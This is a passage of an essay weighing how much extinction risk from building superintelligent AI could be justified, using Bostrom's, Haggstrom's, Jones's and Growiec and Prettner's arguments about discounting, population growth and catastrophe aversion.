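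A defender of Bostrom could also say that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who may live centuries from now, so his assumption is closer to normal politics than a theory that counts everybody equally. But governments also plan for climate change and store nuclear waste with later generations in mind. Their behavior is consistent with giving future people less weight than present people, but not with giving them no weight.

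Haggstrom also objects to how Bostrom presents his results. Bostrom states that he is adopting a person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. Haggstrom calls this "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless recommendations as mere consequences of an assumption. Bostrom does say that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself. Yet he ends with a slogan for anyone who wants a practical upshot, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which readers could easily take as advice. It means that developers should move quickly to build the technology and then perhaps pause before using it.

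Haggstrom would also require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, a condition that Bostrom doesn't discuss. A majority vote would reveal how much people care about their descendants, which economists otherwise have to guess. But it would also let the majority risk the lives of those who voted against building it, and future generations would have no vote.

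### If a very large future counts

Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. If humanity could last another million years, for example, one percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as losing 10,000 of those years.

Future people would dominate the calculation even if each counted for very little. The eight billion people alive today have about 320 billion years of life left. A population of that size lasting a million years would live 25,000 times as many years. If we gave each of those years a thousandth of the weight of a present person's year, together they would still count 25 times as much as all the years left to people now alive.

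Yet Jones's planner accepts extinction risks above 90% when she barely discounts the future, because longer lives add people to every future generation and never come without AI. The gain and the loss are then both proportional to the size of the future, so its size cancels out. With no discounting and a fixed number of births each year, doubling lifespans justifies a 50% risk whether humanity would last a thousand years or a billion.

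The result disappears if longer life would eventually come without AI. Suppose humanity will last a million years, and ordinary medicine would double lifespans after a century. AI then adds at most 100 years' worth of today's population to a future that would already contain about two million years' worth, and the cutoff falls from 50% to 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. If medicine took a thousand years, the cutoff would still be 0.05%. The cutoff would be zero even if medicine never extended life, if land or resources limited how many people could be alive at once, because longer lives would then only replace new ones.

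A planner who cares about the far future should therefore accept a large risk only if she believes that refusing AI now means giving up long life forever. That is very hard to believe about a future of a million years, because even if only AI could ever slow ageing, later generations could build safer AI.

### Ten percent of people, or a 10% chance of everyone

Jones's planner is indifferent between an event that kills 10% of people and a 10% chance of extinction, though Jones grants that many people instinctively disagree.

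His model makes the death of a tenth of humanity equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, even for future generations, because it fixes births as a share of the population. If a tenth of humanity died, every later generation would be a tenth smaller. Real populations can recover. If the survivors had enough extra children to shrink the gap by 2% a year, the total loss without discounting would equal five years of a full population. A 10% chance of losing a million-year future is an expected loss of 100,000 years. When the planner discounts at 2%, the losses are much closer, at 2.5 years for the deaths and 5 for the extinction risk.

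Derek Parfit made the philosophical version of this point in the 1980s. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys everything humanity might still have done.

Most people don't see it that way at first. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked British and American respondents about similar disasters, and most thought the step from no disaster to one that killed 80% of people was bigger than the step from there to extinction. Most gave the opposite answer when the question described an extremely good long-term future that extinction would prevent. The instinct Jones mentions may therefore depend on whether people are thinking about the future.

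Researchers have also studied whether people are averse to catastrophes in general, for example whether they consider one accident that kills 100 people worse than 100 accidents that kill one each. Dutch safety guidelines have followed a rule that an accident killing ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. But when Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes surveyed people about safety on the London Underground in 1995, they found no general willingness to pay more to prevent deaths in large accidents than in small ones.

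Fairness can even favor the riskier option. Given a choice between sending one of two people to certain death and giving each an independent 50% chance of dying, most people would share the risk. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but sharing the risk raises the chance of two deaths from zero to 25%. Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that any society that prefers to spread risks evenly has to tolerate some chance of larger disasters.

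These findings are weak evidence about extinction, because life continues for everyone else even after a terrible accident. How bad the planner considers extinction still greatly affects the cutoff. With consumption held constant, the risk justified by halved mortality would fall from 25% to 14% if she counted extinction as twice as bad as the sum of the individual losses, and to 3% if she counted it as ten times as bad.

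### Two kinds of death as reasons for impatience

*The Paradox of Doom* explains why the risks of ordinary death and human extinction look identical to an individual but not to a family or a species. Let m be a person's yearly chance of ordinary death and M the yearly chance of extinction. Someone who cares only about herself discounts the future at roughly m + M, because either event would prevent her from enjoying it. A dynasty that values its descendants as much as its present members discounts the future at m + M − b, where b is the birth rate.

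If births exactly replace deaths, b and m cancel and only M remains, because a family can make up for ordinary deaths by having children but not for extinction. Suppose m is 1% and M is 0.1%, and births adjust to keep the population steady. Halving m then leaves the dynasty's expected future at 1,000 years, while raising M to 0.6% cuts it to 167. The selfish individual would see the two changes as offsetting each other almost exactly.

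Jones's claim that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units" therefore holds for selfish individuals, and for a planner if births don't respond to longer lives. It doesn't hold for a planner who expects births to adjust so that the population stays constant.

Growiec and Prettner also consider the perspective of a gene. A child carries only about half of each parent's genes, so replacing every death with one birth doesn't fully preserve them. Ordinary mortality therefore still reduces the future's value from this perspective, but by less than it does for a selfish individual. They quote the economist Arthur Robson's finding that evolution favors risks that strike individuals separately over equal risks that strike everyone together. A group whose members each face a 10% yearly risk of death can last indefinitely if it has enough children, whereas a group that faces a 10% yearly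 risk of total destruction has about a 1 in 200 chance of lasting 50 years.

The paradox in the title is that learning about extinction risk can make people less willing to prevent it. Suppose a program could remove a one-time 1% chance of extinction this year. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last another 1,000 years, so the program saves ten years on average. If the background risk is 1% a year, humanity can expect only 100 more years, so the program saves one.

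Growiec and Prettner allow a large exception for measures that people believe will lower the background risk itself. Halving that risk doubles the expected future however dangerous the world is, adding 1,000 years if the risk starts at 0.1% and 100 years if it starts at 1%. The paradox therefore applies more to asteroid defense in a world threatened by AI than to research that would make AI permanently safer.
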